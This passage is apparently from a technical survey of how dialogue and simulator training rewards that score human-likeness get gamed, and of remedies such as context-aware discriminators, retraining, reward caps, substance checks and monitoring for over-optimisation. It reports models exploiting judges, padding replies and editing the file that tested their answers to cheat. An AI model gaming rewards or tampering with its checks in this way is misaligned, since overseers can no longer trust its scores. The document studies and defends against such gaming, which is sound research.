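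The two searches can also be combined. Biddulph and Carroll showed the rewriting model scored replies from a system trained by reinforcement learning so that the model could describe the system's habits. For a dialogue metric, this could reduce thousands of puzzling high-scoring replies to a short list of rules.

Another recent method starts from replies that the metric has already scored. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates possible reasons why a scoring model scored one reply above another, then tests them on altered replies. From 50 pairs it extracted six suspected biases, including ones toward needless elaboration and polished or prestigious language. Retraining three scoring models on data built from such findings improved their results on two tests of bias and largely preserved their general accuracy. This method can explain preferences that appear in existing replies, but it would miss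 an exploit that no system has yet used.

### Why a high correlation is not enough

Developers usually validate a metric by its correlation with human ratings. Once they select or train systems by the metric's score, the replies change, and a correlation measured on the old replies may no longer hold. These tests are therefore useful even when the correlation is high. If nobody uses the score this way, it is reasonable to rely on the correlation alone, because real systems don't send the same sentence to everyone and the metric already ranks ordinary replies correctly.

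Deriu and colleagues tested how well metrics agree with human ratings and how they score replies that ought to fail. They collected human ratings of 600 to 800 replies per dataset, written by people and ordinary chatbots. USR Ret had some of the highest correlations with these ratings, at 0.56 on DailyDialog, 0.52 on Empathetic Dialogues and 0.61 on PersonaChat. It also gave nearly perfect scores to parroting on the first two datasets and to a fixed reply about loving music on the third. These results are compatible because the chatbots in the rated sample had not learned to parrot or give a fixed reply.

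A small calculation shows how much the choice of systems matters. Suppose a metric ranks five chatbots in exactly the same order as people do, so the rank correlation is 1. The developer then adds a sixth chatbot that sends everyone the same pleasantry. People rank it last and the metric ranks it first. The formula for rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n³ − n)

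where n is the number of chatbots. The new chatbot's two ranks differ by 5, and each of the others' now differ by 1, so the sum is 25 + 5 = 30. With n = 6, the correlation is 1 − 180/210, or about 0.14. The metric is the same as before, and a single degenerate system has removed most of its apparent validity.

A metric that gave every reply the same low score would pass the probes, since no reply could exploit it, but it would be useless. ATT resisted copying on all three datasets, but on PersonaChat its scores correlated at −0.10 with human ratings. A developer therefore needs evidence of both resistance to gaming and agreement with human ratings. One table can provide both by reporting the correlation twice, once for ordinary systems and once with the degenerate ones included.

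## Designing a training reward that style alone cannot satisfy

A developer who has found a metric's weak spots may still need to use it as a reward. Since Li and colleagues first rewarded a chatbot for fooling a discriminator in 2017, developers have tried several ways to make such a reward harder to game: showing the scorer the conversation as well as the reply, retraining the scorer as the system changes, limiting how much reward a reply can get for seeming human, and adding a separate check of substance. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from user simulators and companion bots. The closest evidence for assistants comes from program repair and story writing.

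### Showing the scorer the context

In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe a companion chatbot with 32 billion parameters. Their first reward came from general-purpose language models prompted to judge whether a person had written a text. The reward kept rising while the chatbot's output grew strange. One output contains "Secular morality?" twice, tells the reader that they are free, loved and brave, and ends in "you, you, you". Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled it human with a confidence of 95 out of 100. Its explanation was that the broken ending showed overflowing emotion, which an AI would struggle to imitate.

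The prompt mentioned coherence and clear intention, but the judge received only the text, so it could not check whether the outburst answered anything. Zhang and colleagues then trained two judges of their own. The context-free judge received only the reply, and the context-aware judge also received the conversation before it. With either judge, the chatbot earned a reward of 1 if the judge gave "human" the higher probability and 0 otherwise.

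On an ordinary test set, the context-free judge was right 90.8% of the time and the context-aware judge 89.5%, while three prompted commercial models scored between 42% and 51%. On a separate set of hard cases, made from strange outputs that had fooled the prompted judge, the context-free judge scored 90.6% and the context-aware judge only 31.3%.

The context-free judge had the better figures but worked worse in reinforcement learning, where the chatbot trained with it learned to sound natural and stopped making sense. The team found only the context-aware judge usable. The hard cases came from an attack on a different judge, so they could show whether a new judge shared the old one's weakness, but not what other weaknesses an attack on the new judge would expose. The context-aware judge's 31.3% is still a warning, because it means the judge accepted most of the nonsense that earlier training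 had produced. The paper gives no count of senseless replies for the context-free judge, so the finding that it failed rests on the team's reading of the output.

The team's training data for the judge came in three kinds:

- Context-free examples are single utterances, labelled according to whether an annotator or a model wrote them. They teach the judge how human wording differs from a machine's.
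- Context-based examples are human dialogues, in some of which a language model's reply replaces the last one. The judge has to assess that reply in the light of what came before.
- Shuffled examples come from swapping the last user messages of two dialogues while leaving the replies in place, so that "just add water" might follow a complaint about a late train.

The shuffled examples turn the mismatched-reply probe into training data. The paper does not state how the team labelled them, but including them makes sense only if the judge learns to reject them. On the context-based examples, a judge could ignore the context and still do well by relying on differences between human and machine wording. On a shuffled example, it can reach the right answer only by checking whether the reply fits the conversation. The team did not train a judge without the shuffled examples, so how much they contributed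 is unknown.

A discriminator can also use the context of a conversation to tell real users from simulated ones without judging the users' messages. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* describes a case where the real users had talked to one assistant and the simulated users to another. When the discriminator received the assistants' turns, it separated the two groups perfectly by the assistants' style, which would have taught the simulator nothing. The developers removed those turns and gave the discriminator the user's messages and a summary of what the user wanted, so it could no longer check whether a message responded to the assistant's last answer. Using the same assistant for both groups would avoid this loss.

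### Retraining the discriminator as the system learns

That discriminator helped train UserLM-2.0, a simulator that Cornell University and Microsoft Research released in October 2026. UserLM-2.0 receives a short description of what a user wants and plays that user for up to six messages. Its developers first trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on real users' messages to chatbots, then applied reinforcement learning. The naturalness part of the reward was 1 if the discriminator gave a probability above 0.5 that the user was real, and 0 otherwise.

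In early experiments, the simulator exploited a fixed discriminator within 75 steps by writing longer messages and holding shorter conversations. The developers read conversations from a full run with a fixed discriminator and found that the simulator had settled on a narrow range of word counts and turn counts that reliably fooled the discriminator.

The developers retrained the discriminator every 25 steps of a 156-step run, on equal numbers of real and simulated conversations. Half of the training data came from the latest 25 steps and the rest from earlier in the run. The recent half trained the discriminator to detect the simulator's newest patterns, and the older half kept the simulator from returning to earlier ones. Retraining closed each loophole, but new ones then appeared. When the developers later tested each discriminator on conversations from every stage, earlier discriminators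 mostly failed to detect later simulated conversations, while later discriminators recognised most of the earlier ones.

The formula for the optimal discriminator helps to explain why an up-to-date one is harder to exploit. If the discriminator is optimal for the current system, the system's average score in a given context is

average score = sum over replies of Q × P / (P + Q) ≤ 1/2

where P and Q are again the reply's probabilities among people and under the system. Each term is at most (P + Q)/4, and those limits add up to one half. The system reaches one half only by matching people exactly. If a system's average score is far above one half, the discriminator is out of date or too weak, and the developer should not read the score as a success.

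The developers compared several versions of the naturalness reward. In the table, the pass rate is the percentage of simulated conversations that met their criterion for naturalness. The other columns give the average score from each of three detectors, on a scale where 100 means certainly human.

| Training | Pass rate | Detector trained on this simulator | Detector trained on all simulators | Pangram |
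|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed discriminator | 11.3 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 10.1 |
| LLM judge rating from 1 to 5 | 14.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 13.1 |
| LLM judge comparing with a real conversation | 24.5 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 23.1 |
| No naturalness reward | 42.0 | 6.6 | 21.0 | 34.4 |
| Before reinforcement learning | 68.2 | 25.3 | 50.7 | 50.7 |
| Retrained discriminator (UserLM-2.0) | 71.8 | 9.4 | 36.1 | 59.2 |
| Real users | 100.0 | 96.4 | 84.3 | 85.1 |

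Rewarding naturalness with a scorer that the simulator could exploit was worse than not rewarding it. Reinforcement learning for the task alone cut the pass rate from 68.2% to 42.0%, and adding a fixed discriminator or an LLM judge to the reward cut it further. Retraining the discriminator left the pass rate slightly above its starting point. Retraining therefore mainly kept the simulator from becoming less natural as it learned the task.

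The results for LLM judges come from a weak judge, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters that answered without reasoning first. With its best prompt, it picked the real conversation from a pair 71% of the time. Simulators trained against the two LLM judges averaged as many as 400 words per message. The paper urges developers to limit their use of LLM judges for naturalness, and it counts *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* among the work that relies on them. But that work uses a far larger judge, limits the reward and penalises unusual lengths, so the experiment does not show that its method fails.

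### What the pass rate hides

A conversation passed if any one of the three detectors gave it a score of at least 0.5. The developers trained a separate copy of the first detector to recognise each simulator, and they trained the second on the output of all the simulators together. The third, Pangram, is a commercial detector of AI-written text that had not been trained on these simulators. It scored roughly the first hundred words of the user's messages. A conversation could pass on Pangram's score even if the other two detectors rated it as almost certainly machine-written.

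The separate scores are less favourable than the pass rate. Reinforcement learning with retraining lowered the average score from the simulator's own detector from 25.3 to 9.4, and from the general detector from 50.7 to 36.1. Only Pangram's score rose. A detector trained to recognise UserLM-2.0 therefore did so more easily after reinforcement learning than before. Retraining helped compared with using no naturalness reward, but the score from the simulator's own detector was only 9.4 with retraining and 6.6 without the reward.

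An experiment that gave no reward for completing the task shows how lenient the criterion is. Its simulator had the highest pass rate of all, 81.2%, although it scored 2.7 on its own detector and 15.3 on the general detector. It scored 78.8 on Pangram.

A specialised detector can be too strict for some purposes, since it may pick up a habit that would never affect a test of an assistant. But UserLM-2.0 is still wordier than real users, which could affect such a test. It uses a median of 59 words for each part of the request it conveys, compared with 34 for real users and 54 before reinforcement learning, so an assistant tested on it would get more text to work from. The simulator came close to people in other ways. For example, about 33% of its messages only repeated earlier information, almost exactly the figure for real users.

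### Training in a few separate rounds

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), in *DIAL*, retrain the discriminator less often and use it differently. Their simulator plays users of Ash, a mental health chatbot from the company Slingshot AI. It began as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which they trained on up to 160,000 real sessions. They then ran three rounds, each with the same steps:

1. The simulator produces a batch of sessions, and a new discriminator learns to tell them from real ones.
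2. The discriminator estimates, after every user message, the probability that the session is real.
3. The developers find the two messages that did most to make a session look simulated, and have the simulator write eight alternatives to each.
4. Pairs of better and worse messages become training data for DPO, the method behind HAL's models, and the updated simulator goes into the next round.

The reward for a message is the change it causes in the discriminator's log odds:

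reward = log(p_t / (1 − p_t)) − log(p_(t−1) / (1 − p_(t−1)))

where p_t is the probability of a real session after message t. If a message raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.8, its reward is log 4, or about 1.39. A pair is kept only if the better message has a positive reward and the worse one a negative reward. This formula assigns credit to single messages, whereas UserLM-2.0's discriminator gives one verdict on a whole conversation.

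Each new discriminator in *DIAL* learns only from the latest simulator, because Zhu and colleagues argue that the preference pairs should reflect the simulator's current behaviour. As a result, nothing in the new discriminator's data discourages tricks from earlier rounds. They also argue that training on a fixed set of pairs "naturally prevents reward hacking", because the simulator cannot keep testing outputs against the discriminator. That claim is too strong, since DPO can also over-optimise under heavy training. Stopping after one batch of pairs limits over-optimisation, and a new discriminator can then detect some of it.

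Encouragingly, the correlation between a newly trained discriminator's verdicts after ten turns and the correct labels fell from 0.80 for the original simulator to 0.34 after three rounds, where 0 would mean guessing. Human annotators picked the real session from a pair 67% of the time before the first round and 55% after the third. The annotators worked for the company and knew the simulators' quirks, which made them harder to fool, but each simulator appeared in only 100 pairs, so part of the drop in their accuracy could be chance.

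Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the simulator was useful. They measured how often 14 versions of the chatbot made mistakes with simulated users and with real ones. The correlation between the two rates rose from 0.53 before the first round to 0.82 after the second, then fell to 0.78 after the third. If the simulator had only copied users' typing habits, it is not obvious why its results would predict where a chatbot fails.

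Training therefore made *DIAL*'s simulator harder for new detectors to recognise and UserLM-2.0 easier. The score from UserLM-2.0's own detector fell even further when the developers removed the task rewards, so the demands of the task don't seem to explain its result. Continuous reinforcement learning may leave a more recognisable pattern than a few rounds of training on filtered pairs. But the simulators also differ in size, data and subject, and nobody has compared the two methods on the same simulator.

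Neither kind of retraining produces a discriminator that a developer can trust to score other systems. The ATT discriminator had been through about 30 rounds of retraining against its own generators, yet Blenderbot defeated it with strings of exclamation marks. Retraining teaches a discriminator about the system it is trained against, so a developer comparing several systems needs a different scorer.

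### Capping the reward at human level

Retraining a judge with hundreds of billions of parameters every few steps takes far more compute than retraining a small discriminator, so a developer with such a judge can instead limit what it rewards. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, from June 2026, does this with Turing-RL, a method that trains a model with 8 billion parameters to write the next message a particular person would send. The judge, a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, receives the person's earlier messages, the current conversation, and the real and simulated replies in random order.

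The judge's score, s, runs from 1 if the real reply seems much more likely to be the person's to 7 if the simulated one does. A score of 4 means that it cannot tell. The reward is

reward = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

so a score of 4 earns 0.5, and scores of 5, 6 and 7 all earn 0.67. A reply that seems much more human than the real one is suspicious, and in preliminary runs the developers had found the simulator gaming the judge in this way.

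For each message, the simulator writes four replies, and training reinforces those with above-average rewards. The judge's scores are capped at 5. If the replies score 5, 5, 7 and 7, they all get the same reward, so the judge's score doesn't favour the exaggerated ones. If they score 2, 3, 4 and 7, the 7 counts as a 5 and still gets the highest reward. The cap stops training from pushing a good imitation towards caricature, but it doesn't penalise a caricature that appears anyway. Because the cap is 5 and not 4, the simulator also gains by seeming slightly more human than the person.

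A second limit applies to length. The developers divide the length of the simulated reply by that of the real one. In chat, ratios from 0.6 to 1.4 carry no penalty. Outside that range,

penalty = min(0.40 × v_short + 0.20 × v_long, 0.40)

where v_short = (0.6 − ratio)/0.6 for replies that are too short, v_long = (ratio − 1.4)/1.4 for replies that are too long, and each is otherwise 0. Suppose the person wrote 10 words. A simulated reply of 28 words has a ratio of 2.8, so v_long is 1 and the penalty is 0.20. A reply of 3 words has a v_short of 0.5 and the same penalty. As one point on the judge's scale is worth about 0.17, either reply loses a little more than a point. For Reddit comments, the free range is narrower, from 0.8 to 1.1.

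This penalty directly blocks the most common exploit but no others. It would be a poor choice for most assistants, because the length of one person's answer is weak evidence of how long a helpful answer should be.

The judge's prompt also requires separate ratings of whether the reply addresses the right point, has a plausible purpose for this person, and matches the person's style. It penalises copying from the person's history, speaking from the wrong side of the conversation, and attacking claims that nobody made. Because two of the three ratings concern fit to the context, a reply with perfect style but no connection to the conversation should score badly.

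To test the result, the developers recruited 360 people to read a user's earlier messages and pick which of two replies was real. The table shows how often they picked the simulated reply, with 95% confidence intervals. Each figure is based on 600 choices.

| Simulator | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | .49 ± .061 | .41 ± .045 |
| Rewarded for similarity in content | .50 ± .055 | .52 ± .049 |
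| Turing-RL | .57 ± .050 | .50 ± .051 |

On Reddit, Turing-RL raised the win rate from .41 to .50, where people could no longer tell the replies apart overall. A reward for saying roughly what the person had said did equally well. A perfect imitation would win half the time. On chat, the other two simulators already won about half the time, but Turing-RL overshot to .57 even with the cap. The paper presents this as the best result because it is significantly higher than both alternatives, but Brunet's measure of indistinguishability is 0.98 for the simulator before reinforcement learning and 0.86 for Turing-RL.

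The overshoot may have come from participants taking the more relevant reply for the human one, rather than from style. An LLM judge rated how closely each reply engaged with the conversation and suited the user, and it scored Turing-RL's chat replies higher than the real ones. In one of the paper's examples, the real user changed the subject while every model stayed on it. Being more relevant than real users is a fault in a simulator, because people do change the subject, but it is nearly the opposite of gaming the reward through style.

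A yes-or-no reward is a simpler kind of cap, since every reply above the threshold earns the same reward. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a separate reward for empathy, using a scoring model called WorldPM. WorldPM chose the better of two replies in 98.0% of test pairs, but the chatbot trained against it soon wrote replies of the maximum length. Replacing the continuous score with a yes or no delayed this problem. Comparing each reply with a good reference answer, instead of scoring it alone, delayed it from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000. Neither change removed the weakness. UserLM-2.0's fixed discriminator also gave a yes-or-no reward, and the simulator still exploited it.

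### Pairing likeness with a check of substance

All the remedies so far improve a single judgment of how human a reply seems. A developer can also score substance separately, so that no amount of human style makes up for its absence. UserLM-2.0's full reward has four parts:

reward = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

- Quality is 0 if the simulator copies its instructions, repeats an earlier message word for word, or starts writing the assistant's side of the conversation, and 1 otherwise.
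- Coverage is the share of the user's goals that the simulator has conveyed, according to an LLM judge.
- Naturalness is the discriminator's verdict of 0 or 1.
- Termination is 0.2 if the simulator ends the conversation after conveying every goal, −0.2 if it stops too early, and 0 if it never stops.

A simulator that conveys 80% of its goals and passes as human but stops too early gets a reward of 1 × (0.8 + 1 − 0.2) = 1.6. If it also repeats a message word for word, its reward is 0.

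A simulator that received the judge's list of goals could also game coverage by paraphrasing the list in its first message, so the developers gave it a vaguer description. For example, the simulator might be told only that the user needs help with a cooking mistake, while the judge checks whether it asks how to save the soup and how to avoid the mistake next time. To score well, the simulator has to work out what such a user would want to know.

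The developers called a conversation valid if it met the quality check, ended properly, covered at least 80% of the goals and passed the naturalness criterion. UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 27.8% before reinforcement learning and 80.2% for real users. A version trained without the coverage and termination rewards produced valid conversations 19.0% of the time, even though it had the highest pass rate for naturalness.

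The figure was low because only 30.3% of the simulator's conversations ended properly. Removing the termination reward alone had almost the same effect, leaving 18.1% valid, so much of the benefit of the separate checks came from teaching the simulator when to stop. Even without a coverage reward, the simulator conveyed 89.8% of its goals. The discriminator received the description of what the user wanted, and real conversations always carried it out, so a conversation that ignored it looked fake. This is good evidence that a likeness reward can encourage substance when the scorer has the right context.

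These checks are imperfect. During training, the coverage judge miscounted by 0.77 goals on average, and the quality judge was right 85% of the time with its best prompt. Because the three rewards in brackets are added, the simulator can offset a low score on one with higher scores on the others. A conversation that conveys everything and ends properly scores 1.2 even if it sounds entirely artificial.

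Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, multiply the two kinds of reward instead:

reward = verifier × discriminator

The verifier gives 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a person wrote the output. The discriminator is trained alongside the system, as in UserLM-2.0. The reward is the product of the two scores, so the average reward equals the share of outputs that are correct multiplied by the discriminator's average score on those correct outputs. A system that is always wrong therefore gets a reward of 0, even if it sounds human.

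None of their experiments involved dialogue, but the one on repairing faulty programs directly tests whether a likeness reward can teach substance. The discriminator received the problem, the faulty program and the proposed repair, and was constantly retrained. A model trained on its score alone learned to make small changes, as human programmers do, but became no better at fixing the fault, so context and retraining were not enough to make the model correct. A model trained on the verifier alone fixed more faults but rewrote whole programs. Training on both raised the share of correct repairs from 50% to 65% and kept the changes small. Damani and colleagues suggest that the examples show directly how small a human repair is, but only implicitly whether it works. The same is probably true of a friend's message about soup, which shows directly that the friend writes in lower case, but only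 implicitly whether the advice is sound.

In another experiment, the discriminator made up for a faulty verifier. The model had to solve arithmetic puzzles but could also edit the file that tested its answers. Models trained on the test results alone cheated in more than 96% of cases, even when training held them close to their starting point. With the discriminator, cheating fell to about 1%, and the share of puzzles that the model really solved rose from 20% to 60%. Cheating began to spread around step 30, then declined, probably because the discriminator had learned that cheating was a sign that a solution came from the model. The method worked even though a tenth of the example solutions, which came from another model, also contained cheating.

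This experiment also showed that cheating remained worthwhile when the scores were added instead of multiplied. A cheating answer that passes the tests but looks obviously machine-made earns 1 + 0 = 1 under addition and 1 × 0 = 0 under multiplication. In program repair the two methods did about equally well, because small changes were already easy to reward and a change could be both small and correct.

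What the discriminator receives also mattered in story writing. When it was given whole stories, it relied heavily on length, and the model's stories swung between long and short during training. Damani and colleagues then had another language model describe each story's plot, tone and style, and gave the discriminator only the descriptions. Training became steadier, and the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred the model's story to a human one rose from 2% to 22%. For dialogue, a developer could give the discriminator a summary of what each reply does, without its typos and slang. Surface style would then have much less influence on the reward, although the summaries could lose details that matter.

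Multiplying the discriminator's score by the verifier's has a drawback for assistants. Suppose the discriminator gives the advice to use unsalted broth a 0.3 probability of being human, because few people say it, and gives "just add water" 0.8. If the verifier accepts both, the more ordinary advice gets the higher reward. Rewarding usefulness and only requiring the tone to stay within an acceptable range avoids this, but open conversation has no check of usefulness as reliable as a program's tests. An LLM judge of usefulness could also be gamed.

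Developers of companions can at least list failures that no style can make up for. *Toward Anthropomorphic Dialogue* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a conversation a score of 0 if the system contradicts its role, repeats itself badly, gives unsafe advice or treats an old memory as a current event. Otherwise, the score is a weighted average of ten separately judged qualities. The best model trained this way met a strict version of the standard in 39% of conversations, compared with 32% for the best model without such training. This is weak evidence of a better companion, because the training reward used the same ten qualities as the test and each model had only about 100 test cases. A conversation also scores 0 if the system reveals that the character is an AI. That rule puts role-play ahead of honesty, which shows that a check of substance depends on the developer's judgment about what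 matters.

### Choosing among the remedies

| Remedy | What it blocks | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the scorer the context, with shuffled examples | Human-sounding replies that don't fit the conversation | More text to process, and real and simulated conversations that involve the same assistant | Replies on the right topic with wrong facts |
| Retraining throughout the run | Exploits that a fixed scorer would keep rewarding | A supply of real conversations, repeated training, and some instability | Habits that appear between updates or that a small discriminator cannot detect |
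| Retraining in a few separate rounds | Long exploitation of one discriminator | New sessions and preference pairs for each round | Tricks from earlier rounds, if the discriminator learns only from the latest one |
| Capping the score | Pressure to seem more human than people | Little, though the cap needs a sensible level | Exploits that reach the cap |
| Penalising unusual length | Padding and very short replies | A real reply for comparison, and less freedom in length | Every exploit unrelated to length |
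| A separate check of substance | Human style with no useful content | A reliable verifier or a further judge | Whatever the check doesn't measure, and errors in the check |

Shuffled examples and a cap are easy to add, so a developer training a user simulator should usually include both. Retraining the discriminator is worthwhile when the run is long enough for the simulator to learn to exploit its weak spots. The discriminator also needs the conversation's context, because if it receives only replies, it will accept human replies sent to the wrong people no matter how often the developer retrains it. For an assistant, the check of substance has to come first. The program-repair experiment suggests that without a reliable check, a likeness reward will mostly teach the assistant to imitate how people write.

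## Watching a training run for the point where score and quality part

No fix removes every weakness from a reward, so developers also need to notice when a system starts to exploit one during training. They can't tell from the reward alone, because it rises both when the system improves and when it games the metric. They need to take other measurements regularly during the run and compare them with the reward.

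### The over-optimisation curve

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the small scorer's score kept rising after the score from the larger model, which stood in for people, had peaked. Where the peak comes depends on how far the system has moved from its starting point. The usual measure of that distance is the KL divergence between the current system and the original:

KL = average of log [ π(reply | context) / π₀(reply | context) ]

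where π is a reply's probability under the current system, π₀ is its probability under the original, and the average covers the replies that the current system gives. If the system now gives only a tenth of its former replies, each ten times as often, the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3.

For best-of-n sampling, the formula is simpler:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Gao and colleagues found that the target score followed a different curve for each kind of optimisation. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the curves are

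- best-of-n: gain in target = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gain in target = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes how fast the target improves at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several and keeping those that fitted. They chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

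Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.3. Then the gain from best-of-n is d(1 − 0.3d), which is highest where 1 − 0.6d = 0, at d = 1.67. This corresponds to a divergence of 2.78 and an n of about 43.

| Replies sampled (n) | d | Gain in target |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 43 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

The curve is nearly flat around its peak. Sampling 16 replies gives more than 95% of the best possible gain, so a developer who stops somewhat early loses little. Sampling 60,000 loses most of the gain, even though the metric's score would be higher than with fewer samples.

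Reinforcement learning moves a system much further from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-n does for the same improvement, so a safe distance for one is a poor guide to a safe distance for the other. Developers often limit the distance with a penalty. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the usual objective as the average reward minus τ × KL, where a larger τ keeps the system closer to its starting point. Gao and colleagues found in their experiments that this penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. At any given distance, the target score was about the same with or without the penalty, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

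The KL penalty also treats every departure from the original system alike, as the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out. A system that learns to answer questions may move as far from the original as one that learns to add "lol". *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) concludes that a developer who watches only the reward and the KL divergence will see no sign of the decline in quality.

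### What later studies confirmed and changed

The formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* used GPT-4's preferences as the target and found that the formula had half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length during training did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

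Gao and colleagues could not find a clear rule for how the amount of preference data affects the peak. Aouad and colleagues trained scorers on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their theory implies that the safe KL divergence grows with the logarithm of that number, so each doubling of the data postpones over-optimisation by the same small amount. They tested this by selecting and reweighting existing replies, not by training a system.

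*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which quality has at most one turning point as n grows in best-of-n sampling. When those conditions hold and quality has clearly begun to fall, sampling more replies won't raise it again. The result doesn't cover training, where a decline might be temporary.

A scorer's accuracy on a fixed test set poorly predicts when a training run will go wrong. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained LLM judges to compare stories, then trained story-writing models against those judges. A separate 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on Reddit votes, rated the results. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, judges that answered immediately produced models whose stories were rated higher.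 One model trained against a reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 and fell to 501 by step 460, when a model trained against an off-the-shelf judge had reached 542.

The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not have caused the difference. The 32-billion-parameter judge also answered immediately, and may have shared some preferences with the judges that came out ahead. A small follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

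### A dialogue model that lost every comparison

Gandhi and colleagues saw the same split between score and quality in dialogue when they rewarded a small Qwen model (3 billion parameters) for matching people's real replies in DailyDialog conversations. The model wrote 16 replies for each context, and the judge scored each reply on similar meaning and on including all the information, with up to 1 point for each. One version of the model replied directly and another wrote out its reasoning first.

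The researchers had first checked Claude Opus 4.5 as a judge by comparing its scores with human ratings on 50 samples. The correlations were above 0.5 for meaning and information but only about 0.35 for intention and style, so they left intention and style out of the reward. Running Claude throughout training would have cost too much, so they used another copy of the small Qwen model as the judge after finding that its scores correlated with Claude's at above 0.5.

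They also trained two versions without a judge, by raising the probability the model assigns to the real replies. In the table, the log-probability column shows how well each model predicts real replies that weren't in its training data, and values closer to 0 are better. The last column shows how often annotators preferred the model's reply to the real one.

| Training | Judge's reward | Log-probability of real replies | Win rate |
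|---|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's reward, no reasoning | about 1.4 | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's reward, with reasoning | about 1.8 | −10.2 | 0% |
| Likelihood, no reasoning | not used | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Likelihood, with reasoning | not used | −1.24 | 49.75% |

If the log-probabilities are averages per token, as their size suggests, training on the judge's reward without reasoning raised perplexity from about 35 to 81, while likelihood training with reasoning lowered it to about 3.5. The fall in log-probability to −10.2 may be exaggerated, because once a model has written out a plan for one reply, it gives every other reply a very low probability, even those a different plan would have led to.

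In the version trained on likelihood with reasoning, the model received more reward when its reasoning made the person's real reply more probable. Gandhi and colleagues had to remove the KL penalty to keep this training stable. Without the penalty, the model could move further from its starting point, and it improved.

However, likelihood training did not guarantee substantive replies. In one conversation, somebody said their cat had run away and they still hoped she would return. The model trained on likelihood without reasoning generated "Do you know where she went?", a question already answered in the conversation. The question sounds human, and only a reader who knows the context would notice the fault.

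The models trained on the judge's reward found several exploits:

- very long replies
- repeated confirmation of details from the conversation
- unnecessary clarifying questions
- several alternative replies in brackets
- word-for-word copies of recent turns

The reward for including all the information probably encouraged some of these additions. It measured how much of the real reply the model had covered, and its description mentions no penalty for extra material, so every added sentence was another chance to match something. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly found that rewarding a judge only for the share of human criticisms it covered tended to encourage gaming, so they used F1, which also penalises irrelevant criticisms.

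Gandhi and colleagues blocked some of the simpler exploits with filters. When they added a reward based on length, the model found other exploits. All the exploits worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, perhaps because it is a better judge or because no model had been trained against it. Either way, its scores could have served as a warning during the run.

The judge was only as large as the model it was judging, and a stronger judge might have taken longer to exploit. The win rates come from two annotators and 100 replies per model, so the difference between 47.25% and 49.75% could easily be due to chance, though losing every comparison could not. The exploits also made the model sound less human, so the experiment doesn't show that human style alone can earn a high score.

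### What to measure during the run

A developer can set aside a few hundred contexts before training and have the system reply to them at regular checkpoints. Experiments by Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, suggest how often to check. The researchers added a bonus to an LLM judge's score when a reply showed a particular habit, such as self-praise or the use of certain words, and recorded the score with and without the bonus. They marked the start of gaming as the training step where the two scores had moved apart and the habit had become common among high-scoring replies.

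Gaming appeared in six of the eight runs, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. In five of those, the gaming habit became at least 40% more common within the next 100 steps. A developer who checked every 100 steps could miss most of that change, so checking every 25 steps is safer. Habits also appeared sooner if they tended to accompany good answers early in training. That is a concern for human-similarity metrics, because in real conversations a casual tone often accompanies a sensible reply.

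The most useful measurement comes from a second scorer that plays no part in training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions, using GPT-4o-mini to check each answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. Three stronger judges from different companies applied the same rubric without affecting training. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly accepted. In medicine, the share that all three outside judges rejected rose from 39% to 65%. The model's score on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

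With a stronger judge in training, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%, and the benchmark score kept rising. The three outside judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without it, they preferred the original's on 78.4%, because the new answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. A second scorer should therefore use a different criterion as well as being a different model. If the reward measures whether a reply sounds human, the second scorer could check whether it deals with what the other person said.

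The size of the gap between the two scores means little, since one judge may be stricter than the other. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) treats a gap that widens during training as the warning sign, because a constant bias in either judge cannot make it widen.

The likelihood a system assigns to held-out human replies is a good second measurement because restyling the system's output can't raise it. A steady fall is a serious warning for a user simulator, but an assistant may show one for a good reason, such as learning to suggest broth where most people would say water.

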